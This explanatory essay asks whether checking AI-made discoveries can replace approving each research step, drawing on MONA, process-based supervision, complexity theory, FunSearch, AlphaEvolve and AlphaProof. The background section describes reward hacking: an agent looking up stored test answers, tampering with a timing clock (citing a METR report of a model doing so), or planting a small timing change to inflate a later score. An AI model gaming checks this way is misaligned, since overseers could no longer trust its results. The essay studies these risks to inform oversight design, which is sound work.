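# Hard to find, easy to check: whether verifying AI discoveries can replace approving each research step

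## Background: approving the steps or checking the result

AI systems now carry out research tasks with many steps, and people can supervise them by judging each step before the system takes it or by judging the final result. Matrix multiplication is a convenient example. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and computers multiply matrices constantly in graphics, weather simulation and AI. For two tables that each have two rows and two columns, the schoolbook method takes eight multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. The same method works on larger tables cut into blocks, so the saving grows with the size of the tables. Suppose a laboratory asks an AI system for an even faster method.

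The laboratory could have a mathematician read every proposal the system makes, such as collecting the known methods, splitting the tables into nine blocks, or running a certain search program overnight. The mathematician rates how sensible each proposal looks, and the system acts only on those that pass. Or the laboratory could let the system work alone for a week and then test the program it delivers. A short script multiplies ten thousand pairs of tables with the new program, compares the answers with those of the schoolbook method, and measures the time. The mathematician may then never learn how the system arrived at its program, and may not need to if the program is only used to multiply tables.

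### The basic terms

The system in this example is an agent, an AI system that pursues a task by choosing one action after another, often with tools such as a code editor or a web browser, and with little human direction. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on training methods, defines a step as a unit of the agent's work that ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from its surroundings that it can take into account. For example, a step ends when the agent runs a search program and reads the output, and an hour of private calculation before that belongs to the same step. Designers therefore have some choice about how large the steps are. A person who approves a step has to judge everything in it, and Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately.

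In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts tasks many times and receives scores, called rewards. An automatic procedure adjusts the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for all the reward that comes after it. If the agent decides on Monday to try nine blocks and delivers a fast program on Friday, training strengthens Monday's decision along with everything else that led to the program. The agent can learn plans that nobody had thought of this way, which is much of the method's appeal for research.

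An overseer is whoever judges the steps. Here it is the mathematician, but it could be a panel of experts or another AI model that imitates their ratings. A checker decides whether to accept the finished product. Here it is the testing script, but in other fields it may be a person or a laboratory experiment. The specification is the exact statement or scoring rule that the checker tests, and it may differ from what people wanted. The script's specification is roughly "correct on these ten thousand pairs, and quicker than the old program on this machine", while the laboratory wanted a method that is correct on all tables and quicker on most machines.

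That gap allows reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the designers would reject if they understood it. An agent with access to the test pairs could deliver a program that looks up stored answers instead of multiplying the matrices. It could also tamper with the clock. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a model that interfered with the timing of its own program after METR had asked it for a fast one. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, traces the problem to proxies, measures that stand in for what people care about, such as passing tests for working code. An overseer's rating is also a proxy. An agent can learn to write proposals that impress mathematicians but do little to improve matrix multiplication, so supervising the steps does not by itself eliminate reward hacking.

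Step approval means rewarding an action by how good it looks to an overseer beforehand, without waiting to see its consequences. A result check means judging the finished product, regardless of how it was produced. Step approval involves more than giving the overseer a veto. A laboratory might require the mathematician to sign off on every action and still train the agent on the speed of the final program. The mathematician could then block some actions, but training would still reward any plan that got past the mathematician and produced a fast program.

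### The spectrum from process to outcome

The best-known argument for supervising steps comes from Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022), who wrote it for Ought, a research organisation then building an AI research assistant called Elicit. They placed machine learning systems on a spectrum from process-based to outcome-based. At the process-based end, people break a task into parts they understand and directly supervise the reasoning in each. At the outcome-based end, they tune the whole system at once for the best final results.

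MuZero is their example of an outcome-based system. It learned to play Go, chess and shogi at expert level without human games to copy or hard-coded rules. It has three parts, one of which looks like a model of how the game unfolds. But because training adjusts all three together to win games, none of them has to represent what its label suggests. They may just be functions that pick good moves when chained together.

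Most of Stuhlmüller and Byun's examples of relying on process come from outside AI. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the deployment plan; they had no earlier copies to learn from. Archaeologists date the first stone tools by the surrounding sediment, whose iron-bearing minerals preserve the state of the earth's magnetic field, and they can't go back to check the date. Similarly, a review of the medical literature is about as trustworthy as its procedure. Someone who wonders whether to take iron supplements can define the question, gather the studies, exclude those with the wrong population or a high risk of bias, and combine the rest.

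Stuhlmüller and Byun thought most practical systems would end up somewhere in the middle. The makers of a program that advises a business, for example, could train it on returns, so that it learns decisions that look good in hindsight. They could instead train it to imitate decisions that look good in foresight to a human supervisor, who would have AI tools for evaluating them thoroughly. Or they could combine the two, using foresight to narrow the options and predicted long-term results to choose among those that look equally good. Similarly, in the matrix problem, the mathematician could approve an approach, and the script could pick the fastest of the many programs the agent writes using that approach. Stuhlmüller and Byun also put Eric Drexler's picture of an economy of AI services in the middle, because each service has a clear role but learns its job from outcomes.

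They gave two reasons for preferring process, one of which is usefulness. Data on outcomes is hard or impossible to get for long-range forecasts, policy decisions and research on making AI safe. A method that needs such data will leave AI weak at these tasks while it becomes strong at holding people's attention or designing toxic molecules. If people can break the long tasks into short ones that make sense separately, they can demonstrate each short task and give feedback on it.

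The other reason is safety. Designers cannot write down an objective such as "cause no side effects that we would dislike if we understood them", so they reward proxies, which do not fully separate what is good from what seems good. As systems become more capable, they optimize these proxies harder. Stuhlmüller and Byun argue that systems will eventually compromise a sensor or corrupt an institution if that is the easier way to raise the proxy. A system might avoid this if people understand the role of every part and have good arguments that each part fills its role.

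Outcome data is not scarce for matrix multiplication, because a script can check a result in minutes. The only remaining argument for supervising the process there is the danger that an AI will game the check. Stuhlmüller and Byun listed theoretical research among the fields that lack outcomes to learn from, but that description no longer fits part of it well. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a small program checks every inference, so a machine can judge the finished proof as an outcome.

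They also did not expect process-based systems to win by default. Almost any system does better on a given measure if its makers tune all the parts jointly to that measure, and the parts then lose their separate meanings. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained end to end had already replaced structured ones. In 2022 they thought either approach could still win. For tasks with checkable answers, training has since focused heavily on outcomes. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of AI agents, gives low cost and high reliability as the main advantages of rewarding correct final answers, and according to *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), most reinforcement learning for reasoning relies on such rewards alone. Google DeepMind's FunSearch, which searches for programs, and AlphaProof, which searches for proofs, both depend on automatic checks of their output.

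Rewarding final answers has a drawback even when the agent isn't gaming the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a score for the final answer doesn't show which step caused the success or failure. Scores for individual steps give more guidance, but they cost more to collect and are easier to hack if they are badly designed. Many step scores are also less strict than step approval. A trainer may base them on how later work turned out, or add them up over the whole task, so that an early action still earns credit for what follows. As Farquhar and colleagues point out, the agent can then again earn reward for setting up a later trick.

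### What step approval offers, and where discovery strains it

*Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, by the AI safety researcher Byrnes, explains more fully how approval can serve as a training signal. It describes a version proposed by Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk. The agent thinks in isolation, with no live internet connection and nobody to talk to, though it may have a stored copy of the web. From time to time it proposes an action in the outside world, such as sending an email or typing a command on a server. For a small share of these proposals, the trainers pause the agent and judge the proposed action without carrying it out. They then adjust the agent only for what it did since its previous proposal. The other actions can go ahead automatically, so the agent still gets things done.

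Stuhlmüller and Byun want to limit the amount of opaque computation inside each part of a system. Karnofsky's version, as Byrnes came to understand it after a long exchange of comments, lets an agent think for five hours in ways no human can follow, provided that nothing leaves the box and that someone may audit the proposal at the end. An agent working on matrices could spend an afternoon on algebra no human understands and still count as under process supervision. Supporters of step approval can therefore disagree about how far a search may run before it needs approval.

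Step approval appeals to safety researchers because it removes the agent's incentive to pursue a hidden plan across several steps. Suppose that early in the week the agent proposes a small, harmless-looking change to the timing code, which will make a later program appear fast. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards that change on Friday, when the score comes in. Step approval bases the reward only on what the mathematician thought of the change at the time, so the agent gains nothing from the plan behind it, even if the mathematician never sees through the plan. MONA, the training method of Farquhar and colleagues, relies on this property. The same property makes discovery harder, because a good step also earns nothing extra when the overseer cannot see its point. One of Strassen's seven products contains terms that belong nowhere in the answer, and only later additions and subtractions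 remove them. A mathematician who knew only the schoolbook method and had to rate that product on its own could reasonably have marked it down as a mistake. An explanation from the agent would help, but Byrnes argues that the audit must be able to pick out a good proposal from a thousand or a million others that look much the same, not just confirm that it is good.

The testing script returns the same verdict on Strassen's method whether or not anyone understands the seven products. But an agent that learns from the script's verdicts also has an incentive to make that small change to the timing code. When can checking the result replace approving the steps, and what would be lost?

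## What makes a discovery hard to find and easy to check

Checking a finished answer is a low-effort substitute for approving each research step only if it takes much less work than finding the answer. Mathematics has old examples of this asymmetry. In 1876 the French mathematician Édouard Lucas showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1, a number with 21 digits, is not prime, but his method did not reveal its factors. The American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole found the factors, 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287, in 1903. He later said the search had taken "three years of Sundays". Anyone who can do long multiplication can confirm the answer in less than an hour.

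The work may take computing time, money or an expert's attention, and a check can need little of one but an impossible amount of another. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, as roughly 17 million lines of Lean code. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that no person could read that much. The organisation that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and declared full confidence in the proof the next day.

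### Certificates and the class NP

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work problems require, has an exact version of "easy to check". It deals mostly with yes-or-no questions, such as "Does the number N have a factor between 2 and k?" Any such factor is a certificate for the answer yes, and checking it takes one division. A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if there is a checker that takes a question and a proposed certificate and behaves as follows:

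- It finishes in polynomial time, which means that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, such as the square or the cube.
- If the true answer is yes, it accepts at least one certificate of reasonable length.
- If the true answer is no, it accepts no certificate at all.

Because of the last condition, it doesn't matter who supplies the certificate. If N has no factor in the range, nothing a liar submits will pass the check. But the definition guarantees quickly checkable evidence only when the answer is yes. For factoring, a complete list of N's prime factors settles the question either way. For many other problems in NP, nobody knows of a short certificate for the answer no.

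The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time without a certificate. Every problem in P is also in NP, because the checker can ignore the certificate and work out the answer itself. The P versus NP problem is whether the two classes are the same. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, puts this informally as whether everything efficiently verifiable is also efficiently computable.

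A fast method for answering the yes-or-no question of whether N has a factor in a given range would also find the factor. One could ask about the lower half of the range, keep whichever half contains a factor, and repeat. For Cole's number, fewer than 70 questions would be enough. If P equals NP, the same approach works for every problem in NP, so a certificate that is quick to check can always be found in polynomial time.

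### Where P versus NP stands

P versus NP was still open in late November 2026, although AI systems had settled two questions close to it. One concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n variables can each be set to true or false so that every condition on a list is satisfied. Each condition involves at most three of the variables, as in "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". A satisfying assignment is a certificate, but there are 2ⁿ assignments to search through. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which dates from 1999, held that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case, growing at least as fast as 2 to the power δn for some fixed δ above zero.

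On October 26, 2026, OpenAI disproved the hypothesis. According to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, OpenAI's algorithm counts the satisfying assignments exactly, in subexponential time and with polynomial memory. Subexponential time can still be very long. An algorithm that takes 2 to the power √n steps is subexponential, but with 10,000 variables it needs about 10³⁰ steps, compared with 10¹² for one that takes n³ steps. Popular AI (2026) pointed out in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* that the result neither establishes that P equals NP nor provides a practical shortcut for every difficult problem.

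The other result pointed the opposite way. On November 23 Anthropic and then OpenAI proved Leslie Valiant's 1970s conjecture, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. It compares two quantities computed from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. There are fast methods for computing determinants of any size, but the new proofs show that no comparably short sequence of additions and multiplications computes the permanent. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) wrote that he had lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the Exponential Time Hypothesis was disproved, then raised it to 96% after Valiant's conjecture was proved. A day later, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he now felt a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far".

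Even that proof would show only that at least one problem in NP has no polynomial-time method that works in all cases, not that any particular discovery is hard to make. Factoring might still have such a method. RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on the difficulty of factoring a product of two large primes, but nobody has proved that this is difficult. In June 2026, Computational Complexity could still describe a happy situation in which advances in computing deliver most of the benefits of P = NP "while our cryptographic codes remain unbreakable". In December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI that unreleased models had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the cryptographic systems. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes advice from Matthew Prince,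 the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, to assume that the disclosure concerns anything using RSA or elliptic curves, another common basis for encryption.

One division provably confirms a factor, but the difficulty of finding factors is only an observation about the methods people know, and AI may be changing it. A laboratory that relies on checking results needs only the proof, because the check takes the same work and is just as reliable even if searching becomes easier.

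### What a search costs

P versus NP is about how work grows as problems get larger. A laboratory that has to pay for a search needs an estimate in dollars. Suppose an AI system produces candidates one after another, each with the same chance p of being a success. Each costs g to produce and c to check, and the search stops at the first success. On average this takes 1/p candidates, so the expected cost is

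(g + c) / p.

Let p be one in a million and g one cent. With an automatic check that costs 0.1 cents, the search costs $11,000 on average, of which $1,000 is for checking. If a human expert reviews each candidate for $50 instead, the search costs about $50 million, nearly all of it spent on reviewing failures, because on average only one candidate in a million succeeds. Keeping the automatic check and having an expert review only the successful candidate would add just $50 to the $11,000.

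These figures are averages, and a search can take more candidates than expected. After a million candidates, there is a 37% chance that none has succeeded. A laboratory that wants to be 95% sure of a success would need to test about three million candidates, which would cost $33,000 with the automatic check.

A cheap check can help even if it can't confirm a discovery on its own. Suppose an automatic test passes every success and one in 10,000 failures, and an expert reviews whatever passes. The expert then reviews about 100 candidates instead of a million, and the search costs roughly $16,000.

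Step approval adds to the cost of every candidate, including the failures. If an expert spends $50 worth of time approving the steps behind each one, the search again costs about $50 million, unless the expert's judgement raises p. It may well, because experts can steer a search away from hopeless approaches. But to bring the cost back to $11,000, approval would have to raise the success rate from one in a million to about one in 220. That is plausible for a routine problem, but much less so for one that is open because no expert knows where to look. Step approval costs much less when one decision covers many candidates. A mathematician who approves a single search program approves all of the million candidates it generates, for $50 in total.

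The formula assumes that the checker makes no mistakes and that the system learns nothing from its failures. In practice, designers use the checker's verdicts to improve the system, so p can rise a lot during training. How much it rises depends on the kind of verdicts the checker gives.

### Wei's verifier's law

In July 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei used the asymmetry to make a prediction about training, in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*. Sudoku and crossword puzzles are among his examples of tasks that take far longer to solve than to verify. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, since the obvious way to check is to add them again. Checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it, and a scientific hypothesis that took a minute to propose may need years of experiments to test.

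Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training an AI system to solve a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He expects AI to solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. The Chinese blogger NOTA6 (2026), in *凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉*, summarises the five conditions that Wei sets for easy verification:

- There is an objective truth about which solutions are good.
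- Checking one solution takes only seconds.
- Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
- The check has little noise, so its verdict closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
- The reward is continuous, so that solutions to one problem can be ranked from worse to better.

Speed and scale matter because training needs so many checks. A million checks of one second each take eleven and a half days on one machine and 17 minutes on a thousand. The continuous reward matters because a system that succeeds once in a million attempts would otherwise score zero on nearly every attempt, and training would have almost nothing to strengthen. A matrix multiplication program that is 2% faster than the last gets a slightly better score, and the system can build on it. Lean, by contrast, only accepts or rejects a complete proof. Trainers can partly make up for that by starting with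 easier theorems, some of which the system will prove.

Passwords show why this last condition matters. Many websites store a scrambled version of each password, called a hash, and a computer can test a guess against it in a fraction of a second. The test is objective and has no noise, and a thousand machines can run it in parallel. But a guess with one wrong letter produces a hash that looks no closer to the right one than any other, so a system learns nothing from failed guesses. Finding a long random password therefore remains infeasible, even though the task meets four of the five conditions. This example doesn't contradict Wei's prediction, which covers only tasks that are "possible to solve". But that qualifier makes his law hard to refute, because a defender can always attribute a failure to impossibility. The law works better as advice on where to expect fast progress, and the run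 of machine-checked proofs in 2026 fits it well.

People can also make a task easier to check by writing an answer key, as in competition mathematics, or a thorough set of tests, as in programming. The essay *rethinking verifiability* separates problems that come with their own check, such as a coding task with test cases, from problems that are checkable only with privileged information, such as the known answers to old competition questions. People can use an answer key to train a system, but not to recognise a discovery, because nobody has the key to an open problem. Checking the result of new work requires a test that people can write before they know the answer.

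### Is checking easier than finding in general?

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth objected to citing P versus NP as evidence that checking is easier than doing, which many people who hope to delegate research to AI systems assume. NP by definition contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the conjecture that P ≠ NP implies only that finding can be harder than checking among those problems. It has no bearing on other problems.

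Wentworth's counterexample concerns programs that halt, meaning they eventually stop instead of running forever. It is easy to write one, such as a program that prints a single word and stops. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it halts, so verifying an arbitrary example is impossible.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that people who delegate work are not in that position, because they can turn down whatever they cannot judge. Suppose someone asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches would require very precise instruments and a careful definition of "tall", but the customer can ask for a taller pile instead. Similarly, someone who wants a program that halts may receive one that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic and stops only if it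 finds one. That person should reject it and ask for a program that obviously halts.

Wentworth thinks this overlooks adversaries. Verification is hard because the verifier has to handle every possible input, and an adversary will look for the inputs that fool it. Asking again helps with submissions that look doubtful, but a successful deception gives the verifier no reason to ask.

Christiano accepted that flaws can be hard to find, since someone hiding a security hole in a program needs only one hiding place, while the defender has to search everywhere. But once somebody points out the hole, which an AI system could do, confirming it is usually easy, and in software carrying out the attack can settle the matter. Christiano had looked at entries to a contest for innocent-looking programs that secretly misbehave, and thought that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once they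 knew where to look. Wentworth answered that nobody would notice the examples that fool everyone, so not having seen any is weak evidence that none exist. Christiano suggested looking for flaws that take one hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to recognise, which would show how the difficulty grows without anyone having to find an undetectable flaw.

One comment on the exchange suggests semiprimes as a cleaner test case than halting programs. A semiprime is the product of two prime numbers, so you can generate a large one by multiplying two large primes. Deciding whether a given large number is a semiprime in general requires factoring it, and no published method can factor numbers with many hundreds of digits in reasonable time. At first sight, this supports Wentworth.

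Christiano's policy easily handles this case, however. The customer refuses bare numbers and asks for the two primes as well, which an honest supplier already has. The customer then multiplies them and runs a standard primality test on each, which takes a computer a moment. A dishonest supplier could fool a customer who accepts bare numbers by sending the product of three large primes, but that number would fail the new check because no two primes multiply to it. Asking again defeats an adversary here because honest suppliers can easily provide a certificate and the checker accepts no false one. There is no such guarantee when the judge is a person reading a persuasive argument, so Wentworth's objection still applies there.

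### Three tasks that share the word "verify"

Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for three different tasks: checking a certificate, deciding whether an object that comes without a certificate has a property, and establishing that an object has no hidden flaw. The number 8,633, which is the product of the primes 89 and 97, can illustrate all three.

Someone who receives 8,633 together with its factors, 89 and 97, only has to check a certificate, in this case by multiplying the two factors. The size of the numbers limits this work, and the supplier cannot increase it, because the checker can refuse any certificate that is too long. The definition of NP describes this situation.

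Someone who receives only the number 8,633, without its factors, has to work out whether it has the claimed property, and how hard that is depends on the property. Lucas could tell that 2⁶⁷ − 1 was not prime without seeing its factors, and computers now easily test much larger numbers for primality. But nobody knows a fast general test for whether a number is semiprime, and no general test can exist for whether a program halts. A buyer who accepts objects without supporting evidence may therefore need to do more work to check one than it took to find, and an adversary can deliberately choose such an object.

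Finally, suppose the buyer wants a product of two primes to use as an RSA key, and so needs to know that nobody else can factor it. The certificate doesn't show this. If the two primes are close together, a method from the seventeenth century finds them almost at once, even when they are hundreds of digits long. Take 8,633, which is 89 × 97. The first square above it is 93², or 8,649. The difference is 16, which is 4², so 8,633 must equal (93 − 4) × (93 + 4). A careful buyer can test for this method and every other one in the literature, but the key is safe only if no practical method works, including those nobody has discovered yet. According to Anthropic and OpenAI, the weaknesses their models found in 2026 had always existed in mathematics that experts had built on.

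Testing has the same limitation. If a new matrix program gives a wrong answer for one pair of tables in a million, the script's ten thousand random tests will miss the fault 99% of the time. If someone planted a fault that affects only one chosen pair, random tests will almost never find it. Each flaw a reviewer finds is easy to confirm, as Christiano argued, but fixing it does not show how many are left.

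A proof sometimes lets people check a certificate instead of searching for hidden flaws. Anyone can write out Strassen's seven products with letters in place of numbers, expand them, and see that they give the right answer for every pair of two-by-two tables. A proof can even cover methods that nobody has invented. In November 2026, as Aaronson recounts, OpenAI proved that the number of operations needed to multiply two n-by-n tables grows roughly like n to the power 2.25, compared with about 2.81 for Strassen's method. The proof shows that no program can do better than 2.25, which testing could never establish because it covers only particular programs.

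However, a proof covers only the property that someone has stated. "Multiplies all tables correctly" is easy to state precisely, but Stuhlmüller and Byun noted that the absence of side effects people would dislike is not. Without a precise statement of that property, a certificate can't prove it.

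## Programs and proofs: discoveries a computer can check

A computer can test a property only if someone has stated it exactly. Mathematics and computing have many such properties, such as "no three of these points lie on a line" and "these steps prove this theorem". AI systems now make discoveries of both kinds by searching through huge numbers of candidates, most of which people never look at.

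### FunSearch and the cap set problem

Google DeepMind built FunSearch in 2023 to search for programs. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes applying it to the cap set problem, which the mathematician Terence Tao called "perhaps my favourite open question".

A small version of the problem uses a grid of nine points, from (0,0) to (2,2). Three different points form a line if their first coordinates add up to a multiple of 3 and their second coordinates do too. For example, (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2) form a line. So do (0,1), (1,0) and (2,2), although this line wraps around from one edge of the grid to the opposite one. A cap set is a set of points that contains no line. The points (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set of size four. Adding any of the other five points would complete a line, and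 no cap set on this grid is larger.

The card game Set, which Scientific American uses to introduce the problem, is the same puzzle in four dimensions. Each card has a shape, a colour, a shading and a number of symbols, with three possibilities for each, so there are 81 cards. At most 20 cards can lie on the table without any three forming a winning trio.

Mathematicians know the exact maximum size of a cap set only up to six dimensions. In eight dimensions there are 6,561 points, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search would have around 3¹⁶⁰⁰ possibilities, a number with more than 760 digits. The largest cap set anyone had found in eight dimensions contained 496 points.

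The researchers wrote two pieces of code before the search began. One was the scoring function, which returns the size of a set if it is a cap set and rejects it otherwise. The other was a skeleton program that goes through the points in order of priority and adds each one that does not complete a line. They left only the priority function for FunSearch to write, and started it off with a version that gave every point the same priority. The search then ran as a loop:

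1. FunSearch picks two earlier priority functions from a database, favouring short ones with high scores, and puts them in a prompt in order of score.
2. A language model writes what should be the next, better version.
3. An evaluator runs the new program and scores the set it builds. It discards programs that crash, take too long or produce an invalid set.
4. The remaining programs go into the database, and the best of them seed later prompts.

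FunSearch keeps several separate populations of programs so that one early success does not take over the search. Periodically, it deletes the worse half of these populations and restarts them from good programs in the others.

The search went through about a million programs. People had approved the scoring function and the skeleton, but only the evaluator assessed the individual programs. The researchers used an existing code-writing model and left it unchanged, so the scores influenced the search only by determining which programs the model was given as examples.

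One of the programs built a cap set of 512 points. Checking this set takes very little work. Any two points determine the third point on their line, so a computer can go through all 130,816 pairs and look up whether the third point is also in the set. The check requires no information about the program that produced the set.

The researchers did read the winning program afterwards and simplified it into a short description of the set. Reading a program also helped them find a better result in a related search, on how fast the largest cap set grows with each added dimension. FunSearch first raised the proven minimum for this growth factor from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then noticed that the program treated the coordinates very symmetrically, and restricting the search to programs of that kind raised the minimum to about 2.220.

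Romera-Paredes and colleagues also used FunSearch on bin packing, in which a program has to fit items into as few bins as possible, placing each item as it arrives. FunSearch found rules that use fewer bins than the standard ones on well-studied kinds of data. The evaluator can verify that a packing is valid and count its bins. But while checking the 512 points proves that they form a cap set, a bin-packing score does not prove that the rule will do well on a different stream of items, because it covers only the test cases.

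### AlphaEvolve and four-by-four matrices

In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which uses the same kind of loop on larger programs. FunSearch rewrote one short Python function, while AlphaEvolve can edit files with hundreds of lines in various languages. It relies on stronger language models, so thousands of attempts are often enough. Its evaluators can run for hours on each candidate.

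AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. For two four-by-four matrices, the schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications. Strassen's method takes 49, because it multiplies two-by-two blocks seven times, and each of those steps takes seven multiplications of single numbers. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers, which can include a multiple of the square root of −1.

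AlphaEvolve found this method by improving a program that searches for such methods. The researchers supplied the original, an ordinary optimization program that adjusts numbers until they describe a valid way to multiply matrices. The evaluator ran each version from many random starting points and scored it by the smallest number of multiplications it reached. The researchers had approved the target, the starting program and the scoring rule, but they did not have to approve any of AlphaEvolve's changes to the program.

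Someone who doubts the 48 products can check them by expanding them in letters, as with Strassen's seven. Each of the 16 entries in the answer then becomes a sum of terms, each pairing one number from the first table with one from the second. For each entry, four of the 256 possible pairs should appear exactly once and the others should cancel. A computer can check all 4,096 coefficients almost instantly.

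Mathematicians soon pointed out that a method from 1970 needs only 46 multiplications. But it works only if a × b always equals b × a, which is true of numbers but not of matrices, so unlike the methods of Strassen and AlphaEvolve, it cannot multiply larger matrices by cutting them into blocks. About a month after the announcement, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic published a method that also takes 48 multiplications and needs no complex numbers.

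Repeating AlphaEvolve's method on blocks of very large tables gives a running time that grows roughly as n^2.79, slightly better than Strassen's n^2.81. Theorists already had methods with an exponent of about 2.37, but these are useful only for tables far larger than anyone multiplies in practice.

Google also used AlphaEvolve to write a rule for assigning jobs to machines in its data centres. The company reported that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of its worldwide computing capacity. Google preferred this rule to one from a neural network partly because engineers could read and debug it. A simulator scored the rule, but a bad rule could disrupt real services, so the score alone was a weaker reason to trust the result than checking the 4,096 coefficients is for a matrix method.

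### AlphaProof

AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for finding proofs in Lean, goes further than FunSearch by training its model on the checker's results. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the system in detail.

To write a proof in Lean, a person or an AI system starts with the statement and applies short commands called tactics. Each tactic changes the list of available facts and the goals that remain. One example in the paper introduces p as the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, where n! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n. This is the first move in a standard proof that there is a prime larger than n. If p were no larger than n, it would divide both n! and n! + 1, and therefore also 1, which is impossible. The move may look strange because the goal does not mention factorials.

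AlphaProof gets a reward of −1 for every tactic, so a proof with 12 tactics in a row scores −12 and shorter proofs score better. If a tactic splits the goal into separate parts, only the longest of their proofs counts. This is ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the value of a tactic depends on everything that comes after it. If introducing n! + 1 leads to a short proof, training makes similar moves more likely, and a mathematician doesn't have to judge the move promising first.

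#### Training

AlphaProof needed many more problems than people had written in Lean. Google DeepMind collected about a million problems in ordinary language and had a version of its Gemini model translate them, usually in several ways, which produced about 80 million Lean statements. Experts had written about 2,500 translations to train the translator, but nobody approved most of its output. In a test on 50 olympiad problems, it translated 60% correctly on the first attempt.

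A wrong translation matters little during training. If the translator drops a condition from a problem, the resulting statement is different and may be false. AlphaProof can still learn from it, because the system tries to prove some statements and disprove others, and Lean can check both proofs and disproofs.

Before this training, the model learned to predict code and mathematical text, and then to imitate about 300,000 individual steps from human proofs in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. In the main stage, it searched for its own proofs, much as a chess program searches for moves. The model suggested tactics and estimated how many more steps each partial proof needed, and a search program explored the most promising branches. Lean rejected invalid tactics immediately. The model then trained on the complete proofs and disproofs, but not on failed attempts.

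This setup gets around the problem that Lean gives no partial credit for an unfinished proof. The system spends most of its effort on problems that are new to it or that it solves only some of the time, and less on those it always or never solves. The main stage took about 80,000 TPU-days of computing, spread over thousands of TPUs, Google's AI chips. Translating the problems took about 100,000 more TPU-days.

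For the hardest problems, AlphaProof trains again after it receives the problem. A Gemini model writes variants of it, sometimes hundreds of thousands, including simpler cases, generalizations and possible intermediate steps. A copy of AlphaProof trains on these variants while repeatedly attempting the original problem. Nobody checks whether the variants are sensible, because they serve only to help the system find a proof, which Lean will check.

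#### The 2024 olympiad

In July 2024 Google DeepMind tried the system on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Experts translated the five problems outside geometry into Lean by hand. One combinatorics problem was so awkward to translate that they had not finished it by the end of the first day. Some problems required an answer as well as a proof, so a Gemini model generated 500 candidate answers for each. AlphaProof disproved 99% of the wrong candidates for one problem and 98% for another, but only 7% for the third.

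AlphaProof solved three of the five problems, including the hardest in the competition, which only five students solved. It needed two to three days for each, while students have nine hours for all six problems. It did not solve the two combinatorics problems. Another system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together, the two systems scored 28 out of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal.

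After Lean had accepted the proofs, the mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers graded them by the official rules and gave them full marks. They judged the expert translations and the finished proofs. The days of training on variants and the many abandoned branches of the search did not affect the grade.

AlphaProof solved more problems when given much more computing. On a collection of 258 older olympiad problems, it solved 33% with an average of two minutes on one TPU per problem, 44% with 12 hours, and 58% with 500 days, which included training on variants. The 500-day version used 360,000 times as much computing as the two-minute version. But the time needed to check a proof depends on the proof itself, not on how long the search took.

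### Why the size of Lean's kernel matters

The tactics in a Lean proof produce a single object called a proof term, which contains every step of the argument. Lean treats a mathematical statement as a type, which is a description of a kind of object, and a proof as an object of that type. For example, a proof of "if P and Q, then Q and P" is a function that takes a pair, made up of a proof of P and a proof of Q, and returns the two proofs in the opposite order. If it returned them in the original order, it would have the wrong type.

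Lean's kernel uses a fixed set of rules to check whether a proof term has the type it should have. The tactics, the language model and the search program can all contain mistakes without making a false theorem pass, because the kernel checks whatever they produce.

Trusting a Lean proof therefore mainly requires trusting the kernel, so the kernel's size matters. MadMode's *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics* describes a Lean checker written in Rust with a core of just over 1,000 lines, or more than 5,000 with the other parts it uses. An expert can read that much code, and other programmers can write their own version and compare the two.

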